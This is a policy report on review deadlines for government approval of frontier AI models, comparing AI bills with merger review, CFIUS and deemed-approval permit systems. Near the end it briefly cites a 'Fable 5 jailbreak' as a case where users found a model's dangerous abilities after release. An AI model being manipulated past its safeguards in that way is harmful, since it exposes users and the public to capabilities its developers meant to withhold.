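The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that draft would require published safety frameworks, audits twice a year and reports of critical incidents. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

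The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Representative Lieu's office, 2026), the act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. As with the FRONTIER Act, the government would step in on its own initiative rather than answer a request.

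The table shows what starts each deadline and what happens when it passes.

| Text | What starts the clock | Period | Effect of a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | A company submits a plan for a real-world test | 30 days | Deemed approval, unless national law does not provide for it |
| EU AI Act, Article 60a | No clock; company and authority must agree on the plan | None | Not stated |
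| EU AI Act, AI Office's reply | A national authority asks it to look into a suspected violation | 4 months | Not stated |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Not stated | Set by statute; no number given | Developer may release |
| Anthropic's framework | Agency imposes an emergency restriction | "A set period"; no number given | Restriction ends unless a court has upheld it |
| 2024 Senate bill | Office accepts the developer's notice | 90 days | Not stated; nothing forbids release in the meantime |
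| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Developer receives the order | 45 days at most | Order ends |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary issues the order | 90 days, renewable | Order ends |
| FRONTIER Act, request to lift an order | Secretary receives the request | 14 days | Not stated |
| Forethought's draft treaty text | No clock; approval needed above 10^27 operations of training | None | Not stated; training can't start without approval |

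Forethought's draft treaty text is the only entry that requires approval before a training run. The FRONTIER Act's time limits can protect only training runs that have begun or that the developer is free to begin.

### Does the US Constitution require a deadline?

If American courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing law might need a deadline to be constitutional. The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks, partly because officials could suppress speech just by delaying a decision.

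The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A theatre owner in Baltimore showed a film without first submitting it to the state board of censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, even though the state conceded that the film would have received a licence. Under Maryland's law, if the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court himself, with no assurance of a prompt ruling. The Court held that, within a short, fixed period, a censor must either license a film or go to court to stop it, and that the court must then decide promptly.

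*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) applied part of this reasoning to licences for adult businesses. The Dallas ordinance gave the police chief 30 days to issue a licence, but health, fire and building officials first had to approve the premises, and they had no deadline. Six justices agreed that the city had to decide within a fixed, reasonable time and that applicants needed access to prompt court review. Only three of the six would also have required the city to start the court case.

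An AI law could easily repeat Dallas's mistake by giving CAISI 30 days to license a model but making it wait for an intelligence agency's classified tests, which had no deadline. The 30-day limit would then do little to prevent delay. Neither case requires silence to count as approval, however. A court would usually strike down the licensing requirement or refuse to enforce it instead.

Anthropic's emergency restriction comes close to meeting the *Freedman* standard, because the government would have to win in court within a fixed time. The FRONTIER Act is further from that standard. Apart from constitutional challenges to the law itself, developers could not ask a court to review a provisional order until a final order replaced it.

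Courts have not settled whether any of this applies to AI. The closest precedent may be *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a mathematician challenged export controls on encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, partly because an application could go to the president, who had no deadline. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

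Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers in that way. If a developer offers the model only as an online service, the developer's claim would depend more on whether the model's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The claim is probably weakest for a training run, which doesn't communicate anything to anyone.

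Even if releasing a model is speech, the *Freedman* safeguards might not apply to government review of it. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that they do not apply to a permit system for events in public parks if officials do not consider what people plan to say. Officials could argue that a test of hacking ability likewise concerns what a model can do and not the ideas it expresses. That argument is weaker for a test of whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen, since the evaluators would be judging the content of its answers.

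These cases would probably not help a joint lab. The First Amendment protects private speakers from the American government, and a lab that several governments own is unlikely to count as a private speaker. Any deadline for its members would have to come from its charter.

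## How do merger-review deadlines work, and who controls them?

Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify competition authorities, which check whether the deal would leave customers with too little choice. The United States has limited the length of these reviews since 1976, the European Union since 1990 and China since 2008. In all three, companies may generally complete a deal if the authority misses its deadline. But in difficult cases, authorities can usually get much more time than the statutes seem to allow. Two American chip companies abandoned acquisitions while waiting for China's approval, although China had not rejected either deal.

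### A merger in the United States

Suppose one software company agrees to buy another, and both have many customers in the United States and Europe. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires both companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They must then usually wait 30 days before closing the purchase. During that time the agencies can end the wait early, let it run out, or demand more documents and data in what lawyers call a second request.

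Most companies never receive a second request. Epstein Becker Green's *Annual HSR Report* counts 41 second requests and 2,006 notified deals in the 2025 fiscal year, a rate of about 2.1%. The vast majority of companies may proceed after the preliminary review, according to the FTC's *Merger Review*.

A second request extends the waiting period until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied, meaning they have handed over essentially everything the agency asked for. The Act doesn't limit how long they may take, and complying can involve millions of documents and, according to Mondaq, millions of dollars in legal fees. If the two software companies file on day 0, receive a second request on day 29 and comply on day 180, the waiting period ends on day 210.

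The agency therefore decides how much information to request, while the speed of the response is up to the companies. If they think a request is too burdensome, they can complain to a senior official who has no direct responsibility for the case. The same official hears disputes over whether they have complied, which is sometimes a significant issue, according to *After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter in *The Merger Review Process*. Once they have complied, the agency can't extend the waiting period again by itself.

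On day 210 the companies may close the deal, but the agencies have not approved it and can still sue. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the agency had let through in 2012 and 2014. The FTC lost in November 2025, after Facebook had spent five years defending the deals.

State governments can also sue. The law firm Dechert, which tracks how long merger investigations take, reports in *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) that the Justice Department closed its eight-month investigation of Paramount Skydance's deal to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, concluding that the merger would help competition. A group of states then sued to block it. The states have since settled, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*.

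Under the HSR Act, an agency that wants to stop a merger after the waiting period has to go to court, so it can't block the deal just by doing nothing. In November 2026, for example, the FTC and 13 states announced a lawsuit to block a $3.5 billion merger of veterinary suppliers (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*).

### How American agencies get more time

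Thirty days is a short time to read millions of documents, so the agencies ask companies to sign timing agreements, promising not to close the deal until some time after the legal waiting period ends. Under a model agreement the FTC published in 2018, companies wait 60 to 90 days after complying, which the FTC calls a benchmark, not an upper limit. This would move the software companies' earliest closing date from day 210 to between day 240 and day 270.

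Companies agree to this partly because the agency could otherwise sue before they had made their case. The FTC warns that companies that restrict its staff's time may lose the chance to meet senior officials before a decision. Companies that agree may also get concessions, for example a limit on how many employees' files they must search. The FTC's model agreement also commits the companies to a court order that prevents them from closing the deal until a judge has ruled on a preliminary injunction.

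Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* reports that negotiating these agreements with the Justice Department had become so burdensome that many companies complied with second requests without one, which left the government only 30 days to review everything. In July 2026 the department responded with a new model agreement that cut the time companies promise to wait after complying from 90 days to 60. It also added an optional fast track, in which companies first hand over the documents most likely to decide the case.

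On the fast track, the department offers a meeting within 21 days and then has 14 days to close the case, narrow its request or demand full compliance. These 35 days begin only when both companies have finished the first set of documents, and the model sets no deadline for agreeing on that set's contents. Still, the episode is evidence that the statutory deadline matters. Companies could refuse extra time because the law let them complete their mergers without permission once the deadline passed, and the government then offered better terms.

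A company can also withdraw its filing and refile, which gives the agency a new 30-day period. Under the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*, the company pays no new fee if it does this during the first waiting period and before a second request. PYMNTS's *With resources down, FTC looks to amend premerger rules* explains that the extra month might let the agency resolve its concerns without a second request.

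### The same merger in the European Union

In Europe, the two software companies would notify the European Commission. The EU Merger Regulation forbids them to complete the deal until the Commission has cleared it or missed its deadline. The Commission has 25 working days for the initial review, called Phase I. It gets 35 if the companies offer remedies, such as selling part of the business, or if a member state asks to take over the case.

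If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens Phase II, which lasts another 90 working days. Remedies offered on or after working day 55 add 15 days, and extensions that the companies request or agree to can add up to 20 more. In the longest case, Phase I takes 35 working days and Phase II takes 125, for a total of 160 working days, or about 32 weeks, not counting holidays.

Under Article 10(6) of the regulation, a merger is deemed approved if the Commission misses its deadline in either phase. This has hardly ever happened, although the Commission has taken thousands of merger decisions. The best-known lapse dates from 1993, when the Commission miscounted the days in a case about the German spice maker Ostmann and missed the date for opening Phase II. The companies still did not get clearance, because Germany had asked for the case and the Commission handed it over. Article 10(6) makes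 an exception for such referrals.

The threat of deemed clearance seems to make the Commission finish its reviews on time. It also gives officials a strong reason to get the information they need before the review period starts. That period begins on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification, so companies usually send drafts first and answer questions about them. They could file without these talks, but the Commission might then find the notification incomplete.

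National authorities have 15 working days to ask the Commission to examine a deal that falls below the usual EU thresholds. According to Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR*, the EU's General Court ruled in July 2025 that this period starts only when someone actively sends the authority enough relevant information, not when they merely inform it of the deal.

### How long difficult reviews take

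Dechert measures investigations from the public announcement of a deal to the outcome. The 2025 averages in the table come from its *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026). The 2026 figures come from its later reports, including *DAMITT Q1 2026* for the single Phase II case.

| Type of review | Time limit in the law | Average in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, significant investigation | 30 days, plus 30 days after the companies comply | 12.3 months | 9.9 months |
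| EU, Phase I with remedies | 35 working days (about 7 weeks) | 11.9 months, about 10 of them before filing | 7.8 months (two cases) |
| EU, Phase II | At most 160 working days including Phase I (about 32 weeks), unless the clock stops | 15.5 months, 8.4 of them before filing | 14.1 months (one case) |

In the EU's Phase I cases, the companies spent more than four fifths of the time in talks before the legal deadline began to run. The Commission wasn't responsible for all of that time, because companies need to collect data and work out remedies. Dechert's figures don't separate that work from waiting for officials. Long talks are also not inevitable. In the two quick cases in 2026, the companies filed about five months after signing, each offering to sell a single business or plant, and got a decision within the standard 35 working days.

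The table covers only the hardest cases. Significant investigations made up about 3% of the EU's cases in 2025, and nearly 90% of all concluded cases went through a simplified procedure. The deadlines appear to work well for routine mergers. A frontier training run would probably resemble a difficult merger, since evaluators would have few similar cases to compare it with and would want a lot of information.

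American merger reviews became faster in 2026, although the HSR Act's deadlines had not changed. Akin (2026), another law firm that tracks these cases, attributes most of the improvement to the Justice Department, whose investigations in the first half of the year were about two months shorter than the FTC's. This may be partly because the department had cleared a backlog of older cases. The way agencies manage their work can evidently change the wait by months.

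If an American agency sues, the companies also have to wait for the court. The two merger cases that reached a court decision in 2025 took 204 days on average. Dechert advises companies that might want to fight in court to allow 16 to 22 months in total.

### How the European Commission stops the clock

The Commission can suspend its deadline if a company fails to supply information it needs. It does this with a formal request under Article 11 of the regulation, and the suspension lasts until the company has answered completely. In 2025 the Commission suspended the deadline in both Phase II cases it concluded.

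The Court of First Instance's *Omya v Commission* (2009) shows how much freedom this gives officials. Omya, a Swiss company, wanted to buy European plants that made a mineral for coating and filling paper. In January 2006 the Commission told Omya that its data were complete and that the review would end by 31 March. The day after giving Omya this notice, the Commission said it intended to approve the deal and sent a draft decision to representatives of the member states.

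Some member states and competitors objected, and several national representatives challenged the draft at a meeting on 22 February. That same day, the Commission began asking Omya about inconsistencies in its data. On 3 March it proposed an extension of 20 working days and said that it could suspend the review if Omya refused. Omya refused. Two days later the Commission declared that some of the January data were wrong, sent Omya 123 questions and stopped the clock with effect from 8 December. Because of the backdating, about nine weeks of review time that had already passed no longer counted towards the deadline.

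Omya answered within two weeks, but the Commission did not approve the deal until July, and only with conditions. Omya had meanwhile gone to court, arguing among other things that the Commission had misused its powers. The court upheld the suspension in February 2009, almost three years after it began (European Commission, *Commission welcomes Court of First Instance judgment confirming its suspension decision*, 2009).

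The court held that the Commission may demand corrections if errors could significantly affect its assessment. It judged the need for information by what officials could reasonably have believed when they asked for it, even if the answers later proved unimportant. Because such decisions involve complex economic judgments, the court would intervene only for procedural failings, factual mistakes, a manifest error of assessment or a misuse of powers.

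The Commission had found real inconsistencies in the data, and new objections are a legitimate reason to check data more carefully. The order of events therefore doesn't prove that the Commission used the errors as an excuse to deal with the governments' objections. The case is still a warning for a joint lab, because if a member government objected late to a training run, the lab's reviewers could find another question to ask about the safety tests, and a court applying the *Omya* standard would rarely stop them.

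According to *Supplementary memorandum by Michel Petite*, the Commission also suspended its review of Oracle's purchase of PeopleSoft, officially for lack of information, while a parallel case was under way in the United States. The Commission cleared the deal in October 2004, the month after the US government lost in court, so the suspension also allowed it to see the American ruling before deciding.

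Withdraw and refile is currently less common in Europe. Dechert counted only one instance among significant cases in 2025, though its *DAMITT Q3 2023* had described a comeback two years earlier.

### Qualcomm and NXP

China's Anti-Monopoly Law gives the regulator 30 days for a first review, up to 90 more for a second and, in some cases, another 60. These periods add up to 180 days, counted from when the regulator accepts the filing as complete. If the regulator makes no decision in time, the companies may complete the merger. The law also covers mergers between foreign companies if their sales in China are large enough.

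In October 2016 Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and contactless payments, for about $38 billion. By early 2018 all but China's of the nine required authorities had approved the deal. In April Qualcomm withdrew its filing and resubmitted it at the request of China's Ministry of Commerce. This restarted the 180-day review period, so the new review could last until 14 October.

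Qualcomm and NXP had set their own deadline. Merger contracts usually name an outside date, after which either company may end the agreement if the deal hasn't closed. Without one, the seller could spend years unable to accept another buyer or make long-term plans. Qualcomm and NXP had already extended theirs to 25 July 2018. When that day ended without a Chinese decision, Qualcomm abandoned the purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

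The Chinese regulator had not missed a deadline. It said afterwards that it regretted the outcome and that it still had time left. It never had to refuse the merger, so Qualcomm had no refusal to appeal.

Qualcomm could have declined to refile in April, but the regulator might then have prohibited the merger before the old deadline expired. Closing without approval while the review continued would have been illegal, and Chinese customers accounted for roughly two thirds of Qualcomm's revenue. A company facing such risks might therefore restart a review deadline that is supposed to protect it.

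Outside dates can cause trouble in American reviews too. Morrison Foerster's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026) describes a $2.35 billion software deal whose outside date was about four months after signing and could be extended once, by a month. The FTC's second request lasted longer than that. In August 2026 a Delaware court barred the buyer from abandoning the deal, because the buyer's conduct had caused the second request, and ordered it to keep seeking clearance. A court can keep a contract in force during a slow review, but only if the contract's terms allow it.

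For a joint lab, the equivalent of an outside date might be the end of its data centre lease or a competitor's upcoming release of a similar model. A member government that knew the date could wait for it to pass if its own review deadline came later.

### Intel and Tower

Intel agreed in February 2022 to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company that makes chips designed by others, for $5.4 billion. It expected to close in about a year. The contract's final deadline for closing was 15 August 2023, and Intel ended the deal the next day and paid Tower $353 million. Intel said it could not get the required approvals in time. It did not name a country, but press reports said the missing approval was China's.

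During Intel's wait, China gave its regulator a new power to stop the clock. An amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law that took effect on 1 August 2022 allows this in three situations:

- The companies have not supplied required documents, and the regulator can't continue without them.
- New facts have emerged that could greatly affect the review, and the regulator needs to verify them.
- The regulator needs to evaluate proposed conditions further, and the companies have asked for a suspension.

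Previously, a review that needed more than 180 days could continue only if the companies withdrew and refiled. The regulator could pressure them to do so, but only they could do it. Now the regulator can suspend a review in the first two situations without their consent, and the law doesn't limit how long the suspension can last. A merger can therefore remain under review for years without reaching day 180.

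The change has some benefits for companies. The regulator must notify them in writing when it stops the clock, and they don't have to start again from the first day. Intel's announcement does not say whether the regulator used the new power in the Tower review, so it is not evidence that the amendment caused that deal to fail.

### Was the delay political?

Nobody has published a Chinese document ordering officials to delay either merger for political reasons. China's Ministry of Commerce said in July 2018 that the Qualcomm review was a competition law matter unrelated to trade friction with the United States.

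That deal raised real competition questions, and an honest regulator could have needed a long time to review it. The ministry had said in April that Qualcomm's proposed remedies might not solve the problems it saw. The European Commission had also opened a Phase II investigation, stopped the clock during it and required commitments from Qualcomm before approving the purchase.

The strongest evidence of political control came after Presidents Trump and Xi met in December 2018, when the White House said that Xi was open to approving the Qualcomm deal if the companies presented it to him again. This was an American account of a private dinner, and it doesn't establish why China had withheld approval in July. But if it was accurate, Xi regarded the approval as something he could offer in trade talks. Qualcomm replied that the deal was over.

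The case that China delayed the merger to retaliate rests mostly on timing. The United States banned sales of American parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, two days after Qualcomm withdrew its filing. American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect less than three weeks before the outside date. Later approvals fit this pattern. China cleared Broadcom's purchase of VMware within a week of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. In July 2025 it cleared the merger of Synopsys and Ansys less than two weeks after Washington lifted export limits on chip-design software. These examples are suggestive, but people are more likely to remember approvals that coincided with a diplomatic event than those that didn't.

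The evidence is weaker for Intel. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2023, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials reviewing several American mergers had asked the companies to offer in China the products they sold elsewhere. Such a demand would have much more to do with American export controls than with competition. Competition concerns are also harder to see in the Tower deal, because Intel had only a small business making chips for other companies. Political motives probably contributed to both failures, but neither company could prove it from an official decision, because the regulator never issued one.

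American officials have also used approvals to get concessions unrelated to competition. The M&Lawyer's *The Regulatory Minefield* (2026) describes how T-Mobile made commitments about its diversity practices in connection with approvals in 2025. Skydance obtained approval to merge with Paramount after resolving litigation with President Trump and agreeing to measures against political bias in its content. Much of this bargaining took place at the Federal Communications Commission, which has to approve transfers of broadcasting and wireless licences. Its 180-day target for merger reviews is not binding, so a company can't close the deal just because the date has passed, and officials can keep asking for concessions while it waits.

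## Do deadlines restrain national-security review of foreign investment?

A foreign company that buys an American one may face a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that looks for risks to national security. Congress has set a deadline for every stage of this review, but a deal is never approved just because a deadline passes. CFIUS usually meets its deadlines. When it isn't ready to clear a deal, the companies often withdraw and refile. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel filed three times, and then the president banned their merger. A new president allowed it in June 2025.

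### The stages of a review

The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS. The other voting members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat but doesn't vote.

Most filings are voluntary. Companies can submit either a full notice or a declaration, a short form of about five pages. The U.S. Code sets a time limit for each stage.

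| Stage | Limit | Possible outcomes | If the deadline passes in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, a review that CFIUS opens itself, or a reply that it can't reach a conclusion | No clearance; the companies can file a full notice |
| Review of a notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation | No clearance |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, often with conditions, or referral to the president | No clearance, and the president's deadline may never start |
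| President | 15 days | Permission, suspension or prohibition | No clearance |

A notice that uses every stage in full takes 120 days. The president's 15 days start when CFIUS finishes its investigation or refers the deal, whichever comes first. On a literal reading, the president would have no deadline if CFIUS did neither.

The first 45 days begin when CFIUS accepts the notice as complete. If the companies concede that the deal falls under its authority, CFIUS has 10 business days to accept the notice or explain in writing what is missing. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS says it took an average of 3.4 business days to accept a formal notice. The completeness check therefore causes much less delay than the talks before a European merger filing.

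The intelligence analysis has its own deadline, 30 days after acceptance, whereas the Dallas licensing law set none for its inspectors.

All the deadlines stop during a government shutdown. Shutdowns stopped the deadlines for cases filed in 2025 for more than 120 days in total, which is longer than the whole statutory process. The longest shutdown, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, one of the committee's member agencies, but it stopped the deadlines for the entire committee.

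### Why companies want an express clearance

The law doesn't generally stop companies from completing a deal while they wait for a decision, although CFIUS can suspend the deal during a review or investigation. But a completed deal has legal protection, known as a safe harbor, only if CFIUS has told the companies in writing that it has finished all action or the president has announced a decision not to intervene. After that, the government can reopen the case only in limited circumstances, such as when a company gave false information or seriously broke a condition of the clearance.

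CFIUS can review a deal it has not cleared at any time, because its authority to call in a transaction never expires (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, 2026). Suppose a foreign manufacturer buys an American sensor company without filing, and six years later the sensors turn out to matter to the military. CFIUS could open a review then, and the president could order the manufacturer to sell the company.

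In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential unfiled deals, but it opened official inquiries into only 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Still, the buyer could lose the whole business. Two of the notices filed that year ended in presidential orders that prohibited the purchase and required the buyer to sell.

The deadlines therefore protect companies less than the deadlines in American merger review do. The president can prohibit a foreign purchase without going to court first, and courts can't review that decision or the findings behind it. Companies can still challenge the process, but only in one federal appeals court in Washington. That court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence. If the case depends on classified evidence, the judges read it without the company present.

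### How companies end up refiling

Companies filed 207 notices with CFIUS in 2025. CFIUS investigated 114 (55%), and companies withdrew 61 and refiled 51 of those. According to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, the share of notices that companies withdrew and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025.

CFIUS tends to use all the time it has. Notices that closed in the first stage took an average of 45.4 days, slightly over the limit because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. Notices that closed during an investigation took an average of 82.8 days and a median of 91, so at least half ran to the deadline or beyond. The deadlines clearly affect when officials decide, but shorter ones might just lead to more refilings.

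These figures also understate the wait. They exclude time during government shutdowns, and CFIUS counts a refiled notice as a new one. A deal that used up its first 90 days and was cleared 60 days after refiling would apparently count as a 60-day case in the averages.

In most of the 2025 withdrawals, CFIUS had already told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. These can include keeping certain data in the United States or putting a government-approved director on the board. If the companies had refused to refile, CFIUS would have had to clear a deal it still considered risky or refer it to the president, probably with a recommendation to block it. The president must announce the decision publicly, whereas CFIUS keeps its cases confidential. A company that expects the president to block its deal would usually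 rather refile and wait another three months.

Refiling has largely replaced the formal extension. To extend an investigation, the head of an agency must describe the extraordinary circumstances, and the extension adds only 15 days. CFIUS used the extension eight times in 2025. A refiling can add 90 days and needs only a request from the companies and CFIUS's consent.

Congress seems to have anticipated the problem for the declarations that some deals require, such as certain investments in companies that make sensitive technology. CFIUS may not ask or advise companies to withdraw and refile these mandatory declarations, except to correct significant errors or omissions. No similar ban covers notices. An AI law could extend the ban to every application, although officials could still hint that they were about to refuse. CFIUS can also get more time on a declaration by asking for a full notice,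 as it did 36 times in 2025.

Companies face deadlines too. Since a rule change in November 2024, CFIUS has been able to limit how long they have to reply to the conditions it proposes.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.1 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the deal. U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, which both parties hoped to win in the November 2024 presidential election.

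President Biden announced on 14 March 2024, before CFIUS had begun its review, that U.S. Steel should remain "domestically owned and operated". CFIUS accepted the companies' notice on 26 March and moved to an investigation in May. The companies then withdrew the notice and refiled it with the committee's approval, which gave them a new deadline of 23 September.

Much of what is known about the following months comes from U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel's *Petition for Review* (2025), which opened their lawsuit against the government. The account is one-sided but gives precise dates. The companies say they asked on 23 August to refile again and got no answer. On 31 August, the Saturday of a holiday weekend, CFIUS sent them a 17-page letter that identified its security concerns for the first time, mainly that Nippon Steel might reduce steel production in the United States. After five months of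 review, the companies had one business day to reply, and they sent about 100 pages.

In mid-September CFIUS let Nippon Steel and US Steel refile, which moved the deadline from six weeks before election day to 23 December, almost seven weeks after it. In a Reuters report carried by VOA as *US decision on Nippon bid for US Steel pushed to after election*, a source said the committee needed more time to understand the deal and talk to the companies. A CFIUS lawyer quoted in the report thought the delay would take pressure off the companies because it moved the decision past the election.

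The extra time didn't produce an agreement. According to the companies, CFIUS staff said their superiors had not authorised them to discuss the substance of the proposed security commitments. On 23 December the committee told the companies it could not reach a consensus and referred the deal to Biden. The companies believe the Departments of Defense, State and Treasury thought the proposed commitments would resolve the risk, and that the US Trade Representative led the opposition. CFIUS deliberates in private, so outsiders can't check this.

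Biden blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025, four days before his deadline. In his *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition* (2025), he called a strong, domestically owned steel industry "an essential national security priority". The companies sued, arguing that he had decided in March 2024 for political reasons and that the review had been a sham.

The order prohibiting the deal, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the companies 30 days to abandon it unless CFIUS allowed more time. CFIUS soon extended the deadline from 2 February to 18 June, according to Bloomberg's *US Extends Deadline for Nippon Steel to End US Steel Bid* (2025). The merger contract also set 18 June as the last day for completing the purchase.

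President Trump had promised during the campaign to block the deal. He ordered CFIUS on 7 April, in a memorandum titled *Review of Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition*, to review it again and report within 45 days. The committee reported on 21 May, a day early. On 13 June Trump changed Biden's prohibition to allow the purchase if the companies signed a national security agreement that the government had drafted. The companies completed the merger on 18 June, the last day available, and dropped their lawsuit.

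The first presidential decision had come 283 days after CFIUS accepted the original notice, and the approval came after 444 days.

### Did the deadlines limit political timing?

The deadlines did force some decisions. CFIUS's members disagreed in December, but they could not leave the case open. The committee had to refer the deal to Biden, agree to another refiling or break the law. Biden then had to announce a decision and sign formal findings, which gave the companies something to challenge in court, whereas Qualcomm never got such a decision from China.

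But the deadlines had little effect on the timing as long as the companies and the committee both preferred another round. The September refiling let the companies avoid a likely prohibition in the middle of a campaign, and let the administration avoid choosing between a close ally and a powerful union just before an election. The steelworkers and U.S. Steel's shareholders also had a stake in the outcome but had no say in whether CFIUS granted more time.

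Because CFIUS must approve every withdrawal, it also had considerable control over which round would be the last. It took about three weeks to grant the August request, while the companies faced a possible prohibition. Another refiling in December would have moved the deadline to March 2025 and left the decision to Trump. Reuters had listed a further extension among the possible outcomes, but the committee referred the deal to Biden, who decided 17 days before he left office. The public record doesn't show whether the companies asked for a fourth round.

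Even the president's decision was not final, because Biden's order reserved the power to issue further orders. Trump relied on that reservation when he reopened the case. Trump's order, also in the Federal Register, came 23 days after the committee's recommendation. The statute gives the president 15 days to act after an ordinary investigation, but it is unclear whether that limit applies to a review he has ordered himself.

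Politics alone may not have decided the outcome. Trump affirmed Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security, but he also found that the agreement would adequately reduce the threat, and he allowed the purchase. The government's draft may have demanded more than the companies had offered in 2024, and a security review can reasonably reach a different result when the terms change.

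In this case, the deadlines mostly divided a political delay into rounds of about 90 days. That had some value, because at the end of each round the government had to answer or agree to another. To limit the total delay, the companies would have needed a safe way to refuse more time, as companies have in American merger review. Under CFIUS rules, a company that refuses to refile risks a prohibition that no court can review on its merits.

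The loose deadlines also saved this deal. If Biden's first date for abandoning it had been final, the merger would have ended two months before Trump ordered the new review. A strict limit on refiling would have hurt companies that were close to agreeing on conditions.

### What carries over to AI

Government sign-off on a frontier model would probably resemble CFIUS review in several ways. Some of the evidence would be classified, such as an intelligence agency's tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer might not be able to tell whether a delay reflected a real danger or politics. An AI law could borrow CFIUS's deadline for the intelligence analysis and its duty to disclose the unclassified reasons. Disclosure should come early, because the steel companies waited five months to learn what they had to fix.

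Several agencies would also have to agree. When CFIUS members can't reach a consensus, those who favour a different recommendation must justify it in writing. A joint lab could likewise require a member government that wanted to stop a training run to explain why in writing. In CFIUS cases these statements are not normally public, which limits their use against political obstruction. The lab's other members would at least need to see the government's explanation.

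A national system could likewise end with a head of government, who can settle a dispute between agencies. This would give the applicant a final decision-maker but expose the decision to the kind of electoral pressure that surrounded the U.S. Steel case. A joint lab would have several heads of government and nobody above them, so referring a request to them would not resolve it if they disagreed.

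U.S. Steel could keep making steel during its 444-day wait, but a lab that waited that long to start a training run might find its planned model obsolete. CFIUS also had 347 notices and declarations to learn from in 2025 alone, far more cases than a reviewer of frontier training runs would probably see in a year.

A safe harbor would be harder to justify for AI than for foreign investment, because users may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after its release, as happened with the Fable 5 jailbreak. The important facts about a purchase, such as who the buyer is and what the company makes, are mostly available during the review. CFIUS's exceptions for false information and broken conditions would not cover a danger nobody knew about, so an AI clearance would need a further exception for new evidence.

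A government can order a foreign buyer to sell a company years after the purchase, which makes it less risky to let a deal go ahead without a clearance. But an order to withdraw an AI model would be almost useless once the developer had published the weights.

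## What happens where silence counts as approval?

Many permit systems let an applicant go ahead when officials miss a deadline, which is more than CFIUS does. American phone companies can upgrade an existing tower after 60 days of silence, and drug developers can start testing a new medicine on people after 30. Deemed approval causes the least trouble where officials have little left to decide. Where the judgments are harder, legislatures have added long lists of exceptions, and officials have restarted the clock or refused requests just to keep control of them.

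| System | What starts the clock | Period | Effect of a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing US phone towers | Company takes the first required step and documents that the change qualifies | 60 days | Request counts as granted once the company gives written notice |
| US small cells | Company submits the application | 60 or 90 days | Company can sue, with a presumption in its favour |
| California building projects | Usually the end of environmental review | Usually 30 to 180 days | Project counts as approved if the public has had notice |
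| EU permits for services | Authority has a complete file | Fixed in advance by each country or authority | Deemed approval, with exceptions |
| State certification of federal projects affecting water | State receives the request | One year at most | State loses its say |
| US trials of new drugs | Regulator receives the application | 30 days | Trial may begin |

### Phone towers and small cells

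The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, applies deemed approval to changes to existing towers but not to small cells, the low-power antennas that companies fix to lamp posts and buildings.

In 2012 Congress told state and local governments that they "may not deny, and shall approve" requests to add, remove or replace equipment on an existing wireless tower, unless the change would substantially alter the tower's dimensions. The FCC's rules give the local authority 60 days to check whether a request qualifies. If the authority doesn't act in time, the request counts as granted, but the grant takes effect only when the company notifies the authority in writing, as Judge Duncan explained in *Montgomery County, Maryland v. Federal Communications Commission* (2015). The company can also ask a court to confirm the permit.

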